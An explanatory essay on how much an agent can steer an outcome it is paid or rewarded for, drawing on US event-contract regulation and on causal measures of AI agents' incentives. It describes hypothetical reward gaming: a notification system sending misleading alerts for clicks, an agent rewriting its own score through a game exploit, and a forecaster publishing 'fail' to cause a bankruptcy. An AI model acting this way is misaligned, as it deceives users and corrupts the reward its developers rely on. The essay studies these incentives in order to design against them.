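# Influenceability as a test for event contracts and AI rewards

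## What is the difference between forecasting an event and steering it?

Influenceability is how much a particular agent can change the probability of a particular outcome, given the actions and time available to it. It matters when someone receives money or a score based on how an event turns out. For example, people trade contracts on elections, storms and speeches, and engineers train AI systems by scoring the results of what the systems do. In both settings, the reward can draw out knowledge about the event or give the recipient a reason to bring it about. An event is steerable for an agent that can bring it about or make it noticeably more likely.

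Three payoffs show the difference. One contract pays $1 if an official weather station records rain tomorrow. Another pays $1 if a politician says "tariff" in a speech tomorrow evening. The third payoff is an AI system's training reward. The system chooses which notification to send to a phone user, and its training software gives it a reward of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the rain contract costs 40 cents. A trader with good reason to put the chance of rain at 60% expects to make 20 cents on it (0.60 × $1, less the 40 cents). To do better, the trader needs a better forecast, because an ordinary trader can't make rain more likely. Now suppose the politician buys the speech contract at the same price. The politician can say "tariff" and make 60 cents for certain, so skill at predicting speeches hardly matters. Although the two contracts have the same form, the speech contract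 rewards the politician for an action rather than a forecast.

The notification system is in the same position as the politician. Because it chooses the notifications, it can score better by sending whatever people click on, and an alarming or misleading message may get more clicks than a useful one. If someone else chose the notifications and the system only predicted the clicks, it could score better only by predicting better.

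### Contracts, settlement and reward

The rain and speech payoffs are event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. In the United States, an exchange that offers them to the general public must register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. A law firm's guide, Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, gives an example similar to the rain contract. A trader pays $0.75 for a contract that pays $1 if more than 8 inches of snow fall in New York City on a given day. If 10 inches fall, the trader makes $0.25. Cornerstone Research's *Event Contracts* (2025) explains that the market price at any moment reflects the probability traders collectively assign to the event. A price of $0.75 therefore implies roughly a 75% chance.

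These contracts used to be rare. Exchanges listed about five new ones a year from 2006 to 2020, 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment. Contracts on spoken words, or "mention markets", now attract large sums. Front Office Sports, a sports business outlet, reported more than $28 million of trading on which words and phrases President Trump would use in the 2026 State of the Union address.

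Every event contract needs a settlement, which is an official decision, based on data, about whether the event happened. For the rain contract, the data are the station's readings. For the speech, somebody has to compare a recording or transcript with the contract's wording, and small differences can cause problems. At a college football game in December 2025, the announcer said that a defender "turfs" the quarterback, while traders on the exchange Kalshi had bet on the word "turf". The market's odds on "Yes" surged from 25% right after the play, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026). Everyone could hear the word, but the exchange's rules determined whether it counted. The trade outlet InGame reported that CFTC staff expect an exchange's filing to identify the data sources for settlement and assess their reliability and objectivity.

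When engineers train an AI system by trial and error (reinforcement learning), reward takes the place of the payout. After the system acts, software records what follows and turns the record into a number, and training makes actions with high numbers more frequent. For the notification system, the record is a log of clicks, which plays the same role as the station's readings. Unlike a trader, who already wants money, the AI system doesn't need to want the reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to precede the clicks, whether or not anybody intended it.

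### Observing and intervening

The contrast between forecasting and steering rests on an older distinction in the study of causation, between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value from outside. A wet rain gauge is strong evidence of rain, but pouring water into the gauge doesn't make rain any more likely. In the notation popularised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(rain | gauge wet) is the probability of rain given that the gauge is found to be wet, and P(rain | do(gauge wet)) is the probability of rain if someone makes it wet.

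The two numbers can differ even where the influence is real. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 phone users, 200 follow football. Followers click on a football alert 40% of the time and everyone else 5% of the time. If the system has sent the alert to 180 followers and 20 others, about 73 of those 200 people click, so P(click | alert) is 36.5%. Had the system sent the alert to all 1,000, about 120 would have clicked, so P(click | do(alert)) is 12% for a user picked at random. Someone guessing whether a past recipient clicked should use 36.5%, but someone deciding whether to send the alert to everybody needs 12%, because much of the higher figure comes from the system's choice of whom to send it to.

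### Influence depends on who is acting, how and by when

Influenceability depends on the agent, its available actions, the outcome and the time span. The politician can decide whether "tariff" comes up in the speech. Members of the audience mostly cannot, although a heckler who shouted a question about tariffs might raise the odds. A speechwriter has a good deal of influence until the draft is final, though the politician can depart from it, and less afterwards. Once the speech is over, not even the politician can change whether the word came up.

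The same goes for the other two payoffs. An ordinary trader cannot make it rain tomorrow, but a company with cloud-seeding aircraft might change the odds a little if the clouds are suitable. The notification system affects tonight's click by choosing tonight's message. Over a year, its messages might also change what the user habitually clicks on. Anyone measuring influence numerically would have to measure that effect separately, because it is a different outcome over a longer period.

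Calling an event easy to manipulate is incomplete without saying who can manipulate it. Michigan Public's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (2026) quotes an unnamed person with knowledge of a CFTC inquiry as calling mention markets "potentially very easy to manipulate". The person whose words are being bet on can plainly manipulate them, but most traders have almost no influence over what that person says.

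US law already has some wording that makes control depend on who is trading. One definition in the statute that the CFTC enforces covers occurrences "beyond the control of the parties to the relevant contract". Read literally, that includes a contract on a speech if two audience members trade it, but not if the speaker has bought it. In its request for comment, the CFTC also asked about events under the control of "a single individual or small group of individuals". That description applies regardless of who is trading, so the two phrases can lead to opposite conclusions about the same contract.

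The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (June 2026) separates random events from unpredictable ones. The result of a game of skill may be hard to foresee, but it depends on what the players do. Roulette is random by design and outside any individual's control. A contract on a roulette spin can't reward knowledge, or any action short of cheating, and the CFTC reasons that its price would carry no useful information. Traders can't control rain either, but weather models can forecast it, so the price of a contract on rain can be useful.

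The same position often gives someone both knowledge of an event and influence over it. Theories of prediction markets usually assume that traders may know more than others about an event but can't directly control it. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, point out that this assumption often fails. For example, a congressional staffer may know more than the public about how a key vote will go, and can also affect it.

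The model has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each receive a private signal about, say, an election candidate. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote. The contract pays according to the average of the two votes. If Alice has pushed the price above its starting point of one half, her most profitable vote is 1, whatever her signal was and however Bob votes.

The price can still be informative. When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice sets it at her honest estimate of the average vote. When Bob is likely enough to trade, she sets it at a fixed level that lets them share the profit, and an outsider can learn much less from it. Barring everyone with influence would prevent this but would also remove some of the people whose knowledge makes the price informative.

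### Four ways to profit

Knowing an outcome early and controlling it are easy to confuse in practice. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* describes Kalshi's first two public enforcement cases, from February 2026, as trading on inside information, although Kalshi alleged that the traders either knew the outcome beforehand or could control it. A trader might also change the record or move the price.

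| Way to profit | Rain at the station | Word in the speech | Click on the notification | Influence over the event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome manipulation: changing the event | Seeding the clouds | Saying the word | Sending a misleading alert that draws a click | Yes |
| Settlement manipulation: changing the record | Pouring water into the gauge | Altering the transcript | Writing false clicks into the log | No, only over the record |
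| Price manipulation: trading to move the price | Buying heavily, then selling to those who follow | The same | No counterpart, as there is no market | No |
| Knowing the answer early | Seeing the reading before publication | Reading the script | No counterpart, as the system places no bets | No |

Gabriel Perez, who operated President Trump's teleprompter, is a fairly clean example of early knowledge. He had advance access to the president's remarks and traded on Kalshi's mention markets, but the president chose the words. *Former White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for Kalshi trades* (The Block, 2026) reports that the CFTC ordered Perez to repay nearly $108,000 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty. The crypto exchange LCX, relaying an ABC News report, wrote that Perez sometimes sold in the middle of a speech when Trump skipped prepared passages. Those sales fit a trader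 who knew the script but could not make Trump follow it. Changing the text on the screen would have been steering, and a teleprompter operator might well have been able to do it, so the job can carry influence that its holder never uses.

The case of former congressman George Santos is harder to classify. Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, an outcome he largely controlled. But much of the conduct described in Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) concerns the contracts' price. While holding "Yes" contracts, Santos asked his followers on X which suit he should wear, and he sold after the price rose. The next day he posted a video insisting that he would attend, and about 40 minutes later he began buying "No" contracts. He sold those at a profit after posting that he was watching the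 speech on an airport television.

Santos moved the price with misleading posts rather than the heavy trading used in ordinary price manipulation, and the posts worked because his followers knew that he would decide whether to attend. The CFTC charged him with manipulation, not insider trading. The law firm Akin Gump suggests this is because a person cannot misappropriate information from himself. A staffer who traded on news of an undisclosed flight cancellation could have faced an insider-trading charge, even with no say in whether Santos attended.

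Changing the record is hard to classify because payment depends on the record. Someone who pours water into the rain gauge controls the payout without influencing the rain. "It rained" and "the station recorded rain" are therefore separate outcomes, and a test of influenceability must cover both. For an AI system in training, the recorded outcome may matter more, since the reward comes from the log whether or not a person clicked. By contrast, moving the price changes neither the event nor the record, unless someone who controls one of them reacts to the price.

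### Which contracts to list, and which outcomes to reward

The difference between forecasting an event and steering it matters for two practical decisions. Exchanges and their regulator must decide which event contracts people may trade, and US law allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Developers must decide which outcomes they can safely reward an AI agent for. A single test may seem to suit both decisions: no party should be paid or rewarded based on an outcome it can steer.

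An exchange, however, can keep the speech contract and bar the speaker from trading it. Kalshi's rules, as quoted by Akin Gump, already prohibit trading by anyone with any influence on the event, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". The developer of the notification system has no such option, because the system that sends the messages also receives the reward.

The developer also wouldn't want a system without influence, because a notification system that could not affect whether people open their messages would be useless. Much the same is true of any agent built to get something done. The system can raise the click rate by sending stories worth opening or by sending false alarms. Once the developer knows that clicks are steerable, they still have to find a reward that favours the stories over the alarms.

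## How can an agent's influence over an outcome be measured?

The developer of the notification system knows that the system can affect clicks, but choosing a reward also requires knowing how much. An exchange likewise needs to know how much the people who might trade a contract can affect its outcome. Researchers in causal inference, voting theory, antitrust and information theory have each developed ways to calculate this influence.

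### The highest probability minus the lowest

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it might observe. The simplest measure of influence compares two policies. Suppose someone makes the agent follow policy π and notes the probability of outcome Y, then does the same for policy π′. The agent's influence over Y is the largest gap that any pair of its policies can produce:

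maximum causal effect = max over π, π′ of [P(Y | do(π)) − P(Y | do(π′))]

An agent's maximum causal effect on an outcome is the highest probability the agent can give it minus the lowest. The politician can make "tariff" certain or rule it out, so the politician's maximum causal effect is 1. An ordinary trader's effect on whether it rains tomorrow is 0.

The notification system falls in between. As before, 200 of its 1,000 hypothetical users follow football. They click on a football alert 40% of the time, while the other 800 click on it 5% of the time. Suppose the system can also send a music alert, which football followers click on 5% of the time and everyone else 10%.

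| Policy | Share of users who click |
|---|---|
| Send nothing | 0% |
| Music to followers, football to everyone else | 5% |
| Music to everyone | 9% |
| Football to everyone | 12% |
| Football to followers, music to everyone else | 16% |

The maximum causal effect here is 0.16. Sending everyone the same alert achieves at most 12%, and matching alerts to users adds the other four percentage points, so the definition compares policies rather than single actions. If the system had to send every user an alert, the lowest achievable figure would be 5% and the maximum causal effect would fall to 0.11, even with the same users.

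### Why accuracy and correlation don't reveal influence

How accurately an agent predicts an outcome doesn't show how much influence it has over that outcome. Astronomers predict eclipses extremely well but have no effect on them. A politician who plans to toss a coin at the podium to decide whether to say "tariff" can't predict the evening before whether the word will come up, yet has full control over it.

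Correlation can suggest influence where there is none and hide influence that exists. A wet rain gauge is correlated with rain but doesn't cause it. A heater with a good thermostat works harder on cold days and keeps the room at 20°C, so a log would show no correlation between the heater's output and the room's temperature, even though the room would quickly get cold if someone switched the heater off in January.

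Checking whether one thing's history improves predictions of another is a more refined test, but it can also miss an influence. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes two series, X and Y, that each take the value the other had one step earlier. Every value of Y comes directly from X, but it also equals Y's own value from two steps earlier. Y's past is therefore enough to predict Y perfectly, and X's past adds nothing to the prediction.

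### Voters and coalitions

Voting is a good setting for calculating influence exactly, because everyone's possible actions are known. In *Collective coin flipping, robust voting schemes and minima of Banzhaf values*, Ben-Or and Linial (1985) studied how a group could toss a fair coin together even if some members cheated. *The Influence of Variables on Boolean Functions*, by Kahn, Kalai and Linial, restates their definition of influence. Everyone outside a coalition of one or more voters votes yes or no at random, with equal chances. The coalition's influence is the probability that those votes leave the result undecided.

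In a majority vote among 11 people, a single voter decides the result only if the other ten split five to five. That happens in 252 of the 1,024 ways they can vote, so the voter's influence is 0.246. For n voters, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) gives the influence as the number of ways to split the other n − 1 voters evenly, divided by 2 to the power n − 1. For 101 voters, this is about 0.080. A coalition of three among the 11 can decide the result if three, four or five of the other eight vote yes. That happens in 182 of the 256 ways they can vote, so the coalition's influence is 0.71.

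| Who is acting | Influence | Chance of "yes" if they all vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| One of 101 voters | 0.080 | 54% |
| One of 11 voters | 0.246 | 62% |
| Three of 11 voters | 0.71 | 86% |
| A sole decider | 1 | 100% |

Under majority rule, these influences equal the maximum causal effect, because a coalition's two most extreme policies are to all vote yes and to all vote no. Kahn and colleagues also split influence into a part towards yes, which would matter to someone holding "Yes" contracts on the vote, and a part towards no. For the coalition of three, the part towards yes is the rise in the chance of a yes outcome from 50% to 86%.

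The figures depend heavily on the assumption that everyone else is equally likely to vote yes or no. If each of the others votes yes with probability 0.6, a single voter's influence falls only from 0.246 to 0.20 in a group of 11, but from 0.080 to 0.010 in a group of 101. In a large group, even a modest lean toward one side makes a tie among the other voters very unlikely. A voter can therefore have much less influence over a lopsided vote than over a close one.

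They also depend on treating each voter as a separate agent. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) introduces coalitions through the question of how much a person could change by buying a certain number of votes. In an election with 11 voters, a voter who can buy two other votes has the influence of three voters, so a calculation based only on that voter's own ballot would be far too low.

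Ben-Or and Linial found that dictatorship is the voting rule most vulnerable to cheating, and that some rules resist it considerably better than majority voting does. But Kahn and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no voting rule under which both results are equally likely has a small coalition that can almost always decide the result after everyone else has voted. As the number of voters grows, the coalition's share of them can shrink towards zero. Letting people move in turn can help. Alon and Naor (2002), in *Coin-flipping games immune against linear-sized coalitions*, proved that in some such games a coalition's influence is at most a fixed multiple of its share of the players.

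Adding up individual influences isn't enough to assess an event contract. Each member of a large committee may have little influence alone, while a few members acting together can control the result. The CFTC's question concerns events under the control of a small group, so answering it requires measuring the group's joint influence.

### Platforms and their users

An online platform is more like the notification system than a voter, because it acts on millions of people at once and nobody knows in advance how they will respond. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner developed a measure for this setting so that regulators could assess a firm's power without first settling which market it competes in.

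Performative power starts from what the platform does now. For each alternative the platform could adopt, it takes the expected change in each user's data, such as viewing time or clicks, and averages that change over all users. The largest average is the firm's performative power:

P = max over alternatives f of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

Here z(u) is the user's data under current conduct and z_f(u) is the same user's data under alternative f.

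Unlike the maximum causal effect, which can compare any two policies, this measures change from current conduct. It also counts changes in individuals that cancel out in the total. If the notification system replaced the football alert with the music alert for everyone, the overall click rate would fall by only three points, from 12% to 9%. But the followers' rate would fall by 35 points and everyone else's would rise by five, for an average change of 11 points per person. Someone worried about how much the system can change what people do would probably care more about the 11 points than the three, though the three would matter to someone paid on total clicks.

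Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on what a firm can gain by steering, which means choosing a prediction model partly for the way it will change people's behaviour. Compared with fitting a model to existing data, steering can reduce the firm's expected prediction error by at most 4 × L × P, where P is the firm's performative power and L is the fastest rate at which the error changes as the data change. A firm with little performative power therefore has little to gain from steering. As with voters, though, several firms that are weak individually can have a lot of power if they act together.

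Performative power is a maximum over all alternatives, so the effect of any one of them is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues used an existing estimate of the effect of showing an advertisement in a search engine's first slot instead of its second. The first slot added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of about 0.023.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment on how much the order of results affects clicks. The experiment used a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that could change a page in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements and shopping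 boxes, sometimes along with a swap. If someone repeated a search, it kept the same arrangement.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded each person's first four days and pages that the extension couldn't read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. Google's top result received 43% of clicks when it stayed on top. Moving it down one place reduced that to 24%, and moving it down two places lowered it by 27 percentage points, well over half its traffic. On pages that normally had a shopping box, a one-place drop combined with advertisements and boxes above the results reduced its clicks by 66%.

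Measured by the maximum causal effect, Google's influence over whether a searcher clicks on that result is at least 0.27. The true figure is higher, since Google could remove the result from the page and take its clicks from 43% to zero. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues deliberately kept their changes mild. A Bing experiment in the European Commission's investigation had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

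The researchers recruited people they knew or contacted directly, so the participants may not be typical, although the Commission had reported that a two-place drop had a similar effect in Britain. I think the time span would be the bigger limitation if the figures were meant to describe Google's long-run influence.

The experiment assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how the person searches afterwards. That is reasonable for an occasional swap, but a search engine that permanently buried good results might lose its users' trust and therefore some of its influence.

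### Measuring influence in bits

Information theory offers a different unit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Klyubin and colleagues introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005 to capture, in words quoted in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), "how much control or influence" an agent has. It treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing actions, and the question is how much of the message someone could recover from what the agent's sensors pick up later:

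empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

An agent's empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S′) over every way of choosing actions, p(a). I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the agent's actions A and the later sensor reading S′, which is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. An agent with a switch that reliably controls a light has one bit of empowerment. An agent with four moves has two bits if the moves lead to four distinguishable places, and none if they all lead to the same place.

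The original version fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Later versions, including the one in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), let the agent respond to what it sees along the way. In either version, the maximising p(a) is used only to measure what the agent could do, and the agent may never behave that way.

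Empowerment normally covers everything the agent can sense, which is too broad for a contract or a reward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes how to restrict it to selected parts of the future state, which could be a single outcome. Empowerment is measured in bits, and it can rank agents differently from the change in probability they can cause. One of 11 voters who can't see the other ballots can move the probability of a result between 38% and 62%, which is 0.044 bits. A system that can only send the football alert to everyone or send nothing can move the probability that a random user clicks between 0% and 12%, which is 0.066 bits. The voter has twice the maximum causal effect but less empowerment, because users never click without an alert, so a click is strong evidence that the system sent one. For someone holding a contract that pays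 a fixed sum, the change in probability is more useful, because multiplying it by the payout gives the change in the expected payment.

Another difficulty is that influence counts towards empowerment only if the agent can observe its effects, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). The notification system can be rewarded for a click it never sees, because the training software reads the log, and empowerment would leave out the system's influence on that click.

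Janzing and colleagues measure something closer to what an agent's usual behaviour contributes. To find the strength of the causal link from X to Y, they cut the link and feed Y a random value instead, drawn with the same frequencies as X normally has. They then compare the original system with the cut one using relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In their example, older people ask for a vaccine more often, but it fails more often for them. Cutting the link from people's decisions to their infections means handing out the same number of doses at random. The strength of the link reflects how much the pattern of infections would change.

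This makes causal strength sensitive to habit. If a politician says "tariff" in every speech, replacing the choice with a random draw from past choices changes nothing, so the causal strength is zero. The politician's empowerment over the word is still one bit, and the maximum causal effect is still 1. Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual from potential influence and prefer to measure factual influence, partly because data on rare actions are scarce. Potential influence matters more for contracts and rewards, since a payment may lead the politician to drop the habit. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) also criticizes causal strength for being an average, which can hide large differences between individual cases.

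The measures disagree most when two causes combine. Suppose two officials each set a hidden switch up or down, and a contract pays if the switches differ. The second official decides by tossing a fair coin. The contract then pays with probability 50% whatever the first official does, so the first official's maximum causal effect is 0. But for either position of the second switch, the first switch determines whether the contract pays. Causal strength is therefore one bit if the first official normally sets the switch up half the time and down the other half. Empowerment is one bit for either position of the second switch, no matter how often the first official normally sets the switch up. Ben-Or and Linial's influence is 1, because the result is always undetermined until the first official chooses.

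Janzing and colleagues regard the zero as a defect in measures based on average effects, since the first switch is clearly linked to the payment. For deciding who may be paid, though, zero is the right answer as long as the first official can't see the other switch, because nothing the official does changes the expected payout. An official who can see the other switch before acting can choose a policy of matching it, which makes payment impossible, or of doing the opposite, which makes payment certain. The maximum causal effect then rises from 0 to 1. Calculating it therefore requires knowing what the agent can see before acting, as well as what it can do.

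### Estimating influence from data

In the voting examples, all the probabilities follow from the rules. For a platform or an AI system, someone has to estimate them, which requires variation in the agent's actions, a way to account for common causes of the action and the outcome, and a list of the available actions. A randomised experiment like Powermeter meets the first two requirements. It varies the action by chance, so nothing about the user can explain both the arrangement and the click.

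Without an experiment, the analyst has to adjust for the common causes. In the earlier football example, the click rate among past recipients was 36.5% because the system had sent the alert mostly to followers. The analyst can correct this figure only if the log records who follows football. The correction is to calculate separate click rates for followers and non-followers, then weight them by the groups' true sizes: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

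Adjustment also requires examples of the action in every group. If the system had sent the alert only to followers, the log would have no data on how the other 800 users respond to it. Their click rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the click rate if everyone received it could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. More data from the same system wouldn't narrow that range.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study this problem for platforms whose recommendations follow automatically from users' past behaviour. They define the steerability of consumption as the difference in average consumption between two platform actions, u and u′, under intervention:

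S(u, u′) = E[x | do(u′)] − E[x | do(u)]

Here x is consumption in the period after the action. If a platform always responds to the same history in the same way, we never observe what a different response would have done. Cheng and colleagues prove that outside events can supply the missing variation. For example, a jump in the price of Bitcoin might lead many people to watch cryptocurrency videos regardless of what the platform recommends.

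In the general model, an auditor who sees only the latest step needs such shocks in two consecutive periods. The earlier shock changes the platform's previous recommendations, which carry over into its current ones. The later shock changes what people are watching now. Together they produce the cases the auditor needs to compare, where current viewing is the same but the recommendations differ. The result also requires the platform to respond to changes in viewing, and it assumes that only the most recent period affects the next.

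Adjusting for a longer history leaves less data for each comparison. Cheng and colleagues showed this with US avocado prices and sales from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the action and sales as the outcome, and classifying each as high or low. After adjusting for one period of past sales, they estimated average log sales of 14.95 at high prices and 15.11 at low prices, or roughly 15% fewer avocados sold when prices were high. With five periods of history, five of the 31 sales patterns in the data never occurred with a high price, so the high-price estimate was undefined. With nine periods, the same was true of 73 of 145 patterns. An analyst can avoid these gaps by adjusting for less history, but the estimate will be biased if older events affect both price and sales.

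### Actions that nobody has tried

An action the agent has never taken is a harder problem than the combinations that happened to be missing from the avocado data. Janzing and colleagues note that observation can't reveal the effects of values that never occur, even when the analyst knows the full causal diagram. Suppose the notification system has tried all five policies in the table above but has never sent a false emergency alert. Its log supports a maximum causal effect of at least 0.16, but almost nobody or almost everybody might click the false alert, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.16 to 1.

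It is much easier to show from data that an agent can influence an outcome than to show that it can't. One effective action proves influence, but ruling it out requires data on every action the agent could take, including those nobody has thought of. A statistical model can estimate the effect of an untried action, but that estimate comes from the model's assumptions about how similar the action is to those in the data.

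An upper limit on an agent's influence has to come from knowledge of how the outcome comes about. We can conclude without testing every trading strategy that buying contracts won't cause rain, and the rules of a majority vote limit what one ballot can do. Such a limit is harder to set for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs, because its developer can't list everything it might do.

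The same difficulty arises with people. If a teleprompter operator has never altered a script, the records will show no effect of the operator on any speech, whether the speaker would read out whatever appeared on the screen or would stop at the first unfamiliar word.

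## When does a reward give an agent a reason to use its influence?

A politician who owns no contracts still has full control over whether "tariff" comes up in tomorrow's speech. Buying a contract on the word doesn't add to that influence, but it gives the politician a financial reason to use it. Similarly, every alert from the notification system affects the user's clicks and slightly drains the phone's battery, but the system's reward depends only on clicks, so the reward gives it a reason to influence only those.

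Measures of influence leave out the reward, so they can't distinguish these cases. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes the reward and uses diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by affecting each part of its environment.

### Drawing the decision and the reward

A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect with a decision node for what the agent chooses and a utility node for what it tries to maximise. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses.

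Take a weather forecaster who announces "rain" or "dry" for tomorrow and scores a point if the official station's record agrees. The diagram has two chains of arrows, which meet at the score:

- today's weather → forecast → score
- today's weather → tomorrow's rain → station's record → score

The diagram for the notification system looks like this, if the system knows the user's interests:

- user's interests → choice of alert → click → log → reward
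- user's interests → click
- choice of alert → battery level

Both agents can affect their reward, since otherwise they would have nothing to decide. But the forecaster can do so only by choosing an announcement that matches the record, while the notification system earns its reward by causing a click.

### What an agent would like to control

The value of control over a variable X is the extra reward an agent could expect if it could also set X however it liked:

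value of control = max over π, g of E[U | do(π, g)] − max over π of E[U | do(π)]

Here U is the reward, π is the agent's policy and g is a rule for setting X. If the best possible forecaster is right 80% of the time, being able to control the rain would make it right 100% of the time, so the value of control is 0.2. The notification system's best policy gets clicks from 16% of users. If it could first make every user follow football, it could get clicks from 40%, so its value of control over users' interests is 0.24.

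In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues said that an agent has an "intervention incentive" on any variable with a positive value of control. They proved that this is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the variable to the reward after deleting arrows that bring the agent information it doesn't need. The path may pass through the agent's decision. For example, a forecaster would benefit from a more accurate barometer because it would lead to better forecasts.

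This definition includes things the agent cannot affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under this definition, a chess program has an intervention incentive on making its opponent resign at once, even when none of its moves could cause that. The definition would be useless as a test for event contracts, because everyone who holds a "Yes" contract on rain would like to control the weather and so would have an intervention incentive.

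Everitt and colleagues noted that an agent can't act on some of these incentives, such as wishing that gravity were weaker. They still considered them useful to identify, because a diagram is only an approximation and an agent may find a route of influence that the diagram's designer left out. People have found sequences of moves in a Super Mario game that make it run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score. The value of control shows which parts of a system would be worth attacking if such a route existed, and so which parts need protection.

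### What an agent can gain by controlling

Carey and colleagues repaired the definition by considering only the changes to X that the agent's own decision can make. *Agent Incentives* calls the result an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there is some situation s that can arise and some alternative decision d for which

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | s] ≠ E_π\*[U | s]

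The term U_{X_d} is the reward the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. In effect, the definition splits the decision into two copies, one that determines X and one that determines everything else. We then ask whether changing only the first copy would change the expected reward.

For a football follower, the system's best choice is the football alert, which earns an expected reward of 0.40. If we keep that alert but replace the click with the one the music alert would have produced, the expected reward falls to 0.05, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the click. Replacing the battery level in the same way leaves the expected reward at 0.40. Replacing the user's interests also leaves it at 0.40, because tonight's alert doesn't change them in this diagram.

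| Variable | Would control over it raise the reward? | Can the agent's decision affect it? | Instrumental control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's rain (forecaster) | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy of the barometer (forecaster) | Yes | No | No |
| User's interests tonight (notification system) | Yes | No | No |
| Click (notification system) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Battery level (notification system) | No | Yes | No |

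### Reading incentives off the arrows

We often know which things affect which without knowing by how much. That is enough for the graphical test, which uses only the arrows in the diagram. An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if we can follow arrows from the decision to X and then on to the reward.

The test is sound, meaning that if no such path exists, there is no incentive, whatever numbers we choose. Either the decision can't change X, so swapping in the value X would take under another decision changes nothing, or X can't change the reward. The forecaster's diagram has no path from the forecast to the rain, so we can rule out an incentive to make it rain without knowing any meteorology.

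The test is also complete, meaning that whenever a path exists, at least one set of numbers would produce the incentive. To construct one, let the agent choose 0 or 1, let each variable along the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The reward then equals the agent's choice, so the agent chooses 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the reward would drop from 1 to 0. No test that uses only the arrows could rule out more cases, but a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because the numbers in a real case may be quite different from those in the proof.

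For example, suppose the politician holds one "Yes" contract and one "No" contract on "tariff". The diagram has a path from the speech through the word to each payment. But the payments always add up to $1, so the politician gains nothing financially by saying the word or avoiding it.

The arrows don't show the size of an incentive either. A politician with $10 at stake has the same diagram as one with $1 million at stake. Carey (2024) acknowledges both limits in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* and notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows it. The test is therefore much better at ruling out an incentive than at showing that one exists.

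### What happens when people read the forecast

Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts can give it a reason to influence events if its forecasts affect them. In a causal diagram of the task, this effect adds a single arrow from the forecast to the outcome. Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider a question-answering system whose reward depends on whether its answers are correct. If nobody acts on the answers, the system can improve its score only by predicting better. But if investors read a respected system's prediction that a company will go bankrupt, they may pull out their money and cause the bankruptcy.

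Suppose a system is rewarded for correctly predicting whether a company will fail. If nobody hears its answer, the company has a 30% chance of failing, so the best answer is "survive", which is right 70% of the time. But publishing "survive" would reassure lenders and cut the chance of failure to 20%, while publishing "fail" would raise it to 90%. If published, "survive" would be right 80% of the time and "fail" would be right 90% of the time. The system therefore does best by publishing "fail", which triples the company's chance of failing.

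The formal definition leads to the same conclusion. If the answer stayed "fail" but the company met the fate it would have had if the system had published "survive", the answer would be right only 20% of the time instead of 90%. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the company's fate. The added arrow runs from the answer to the lenders' behaviour, and existing arrows lead from there to the company's fate and the reward.

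Publishing a forecast doesn't always have this effect. A rain forecast changes how many people carry umbrellas, but umbrellas don't change the weather, so the new arrow doesn't complete a path from the forecast through the rain to the forecaster's score. If the score depended on predicting umbrella sales instead, publishing the forecast would complete a path through those sales.

### More than one decision

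The definitions so far cover an agent that makes a single decision. When an agent makes several, its incentive at one decision can depend on what it does at the others. Carey's example is a lock whose combination is 9, 9. An agent that has set the first digit to 9 has a reason to set the second to 9 as well. If it has set the first digit to 8, the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is, so it has no such reason.

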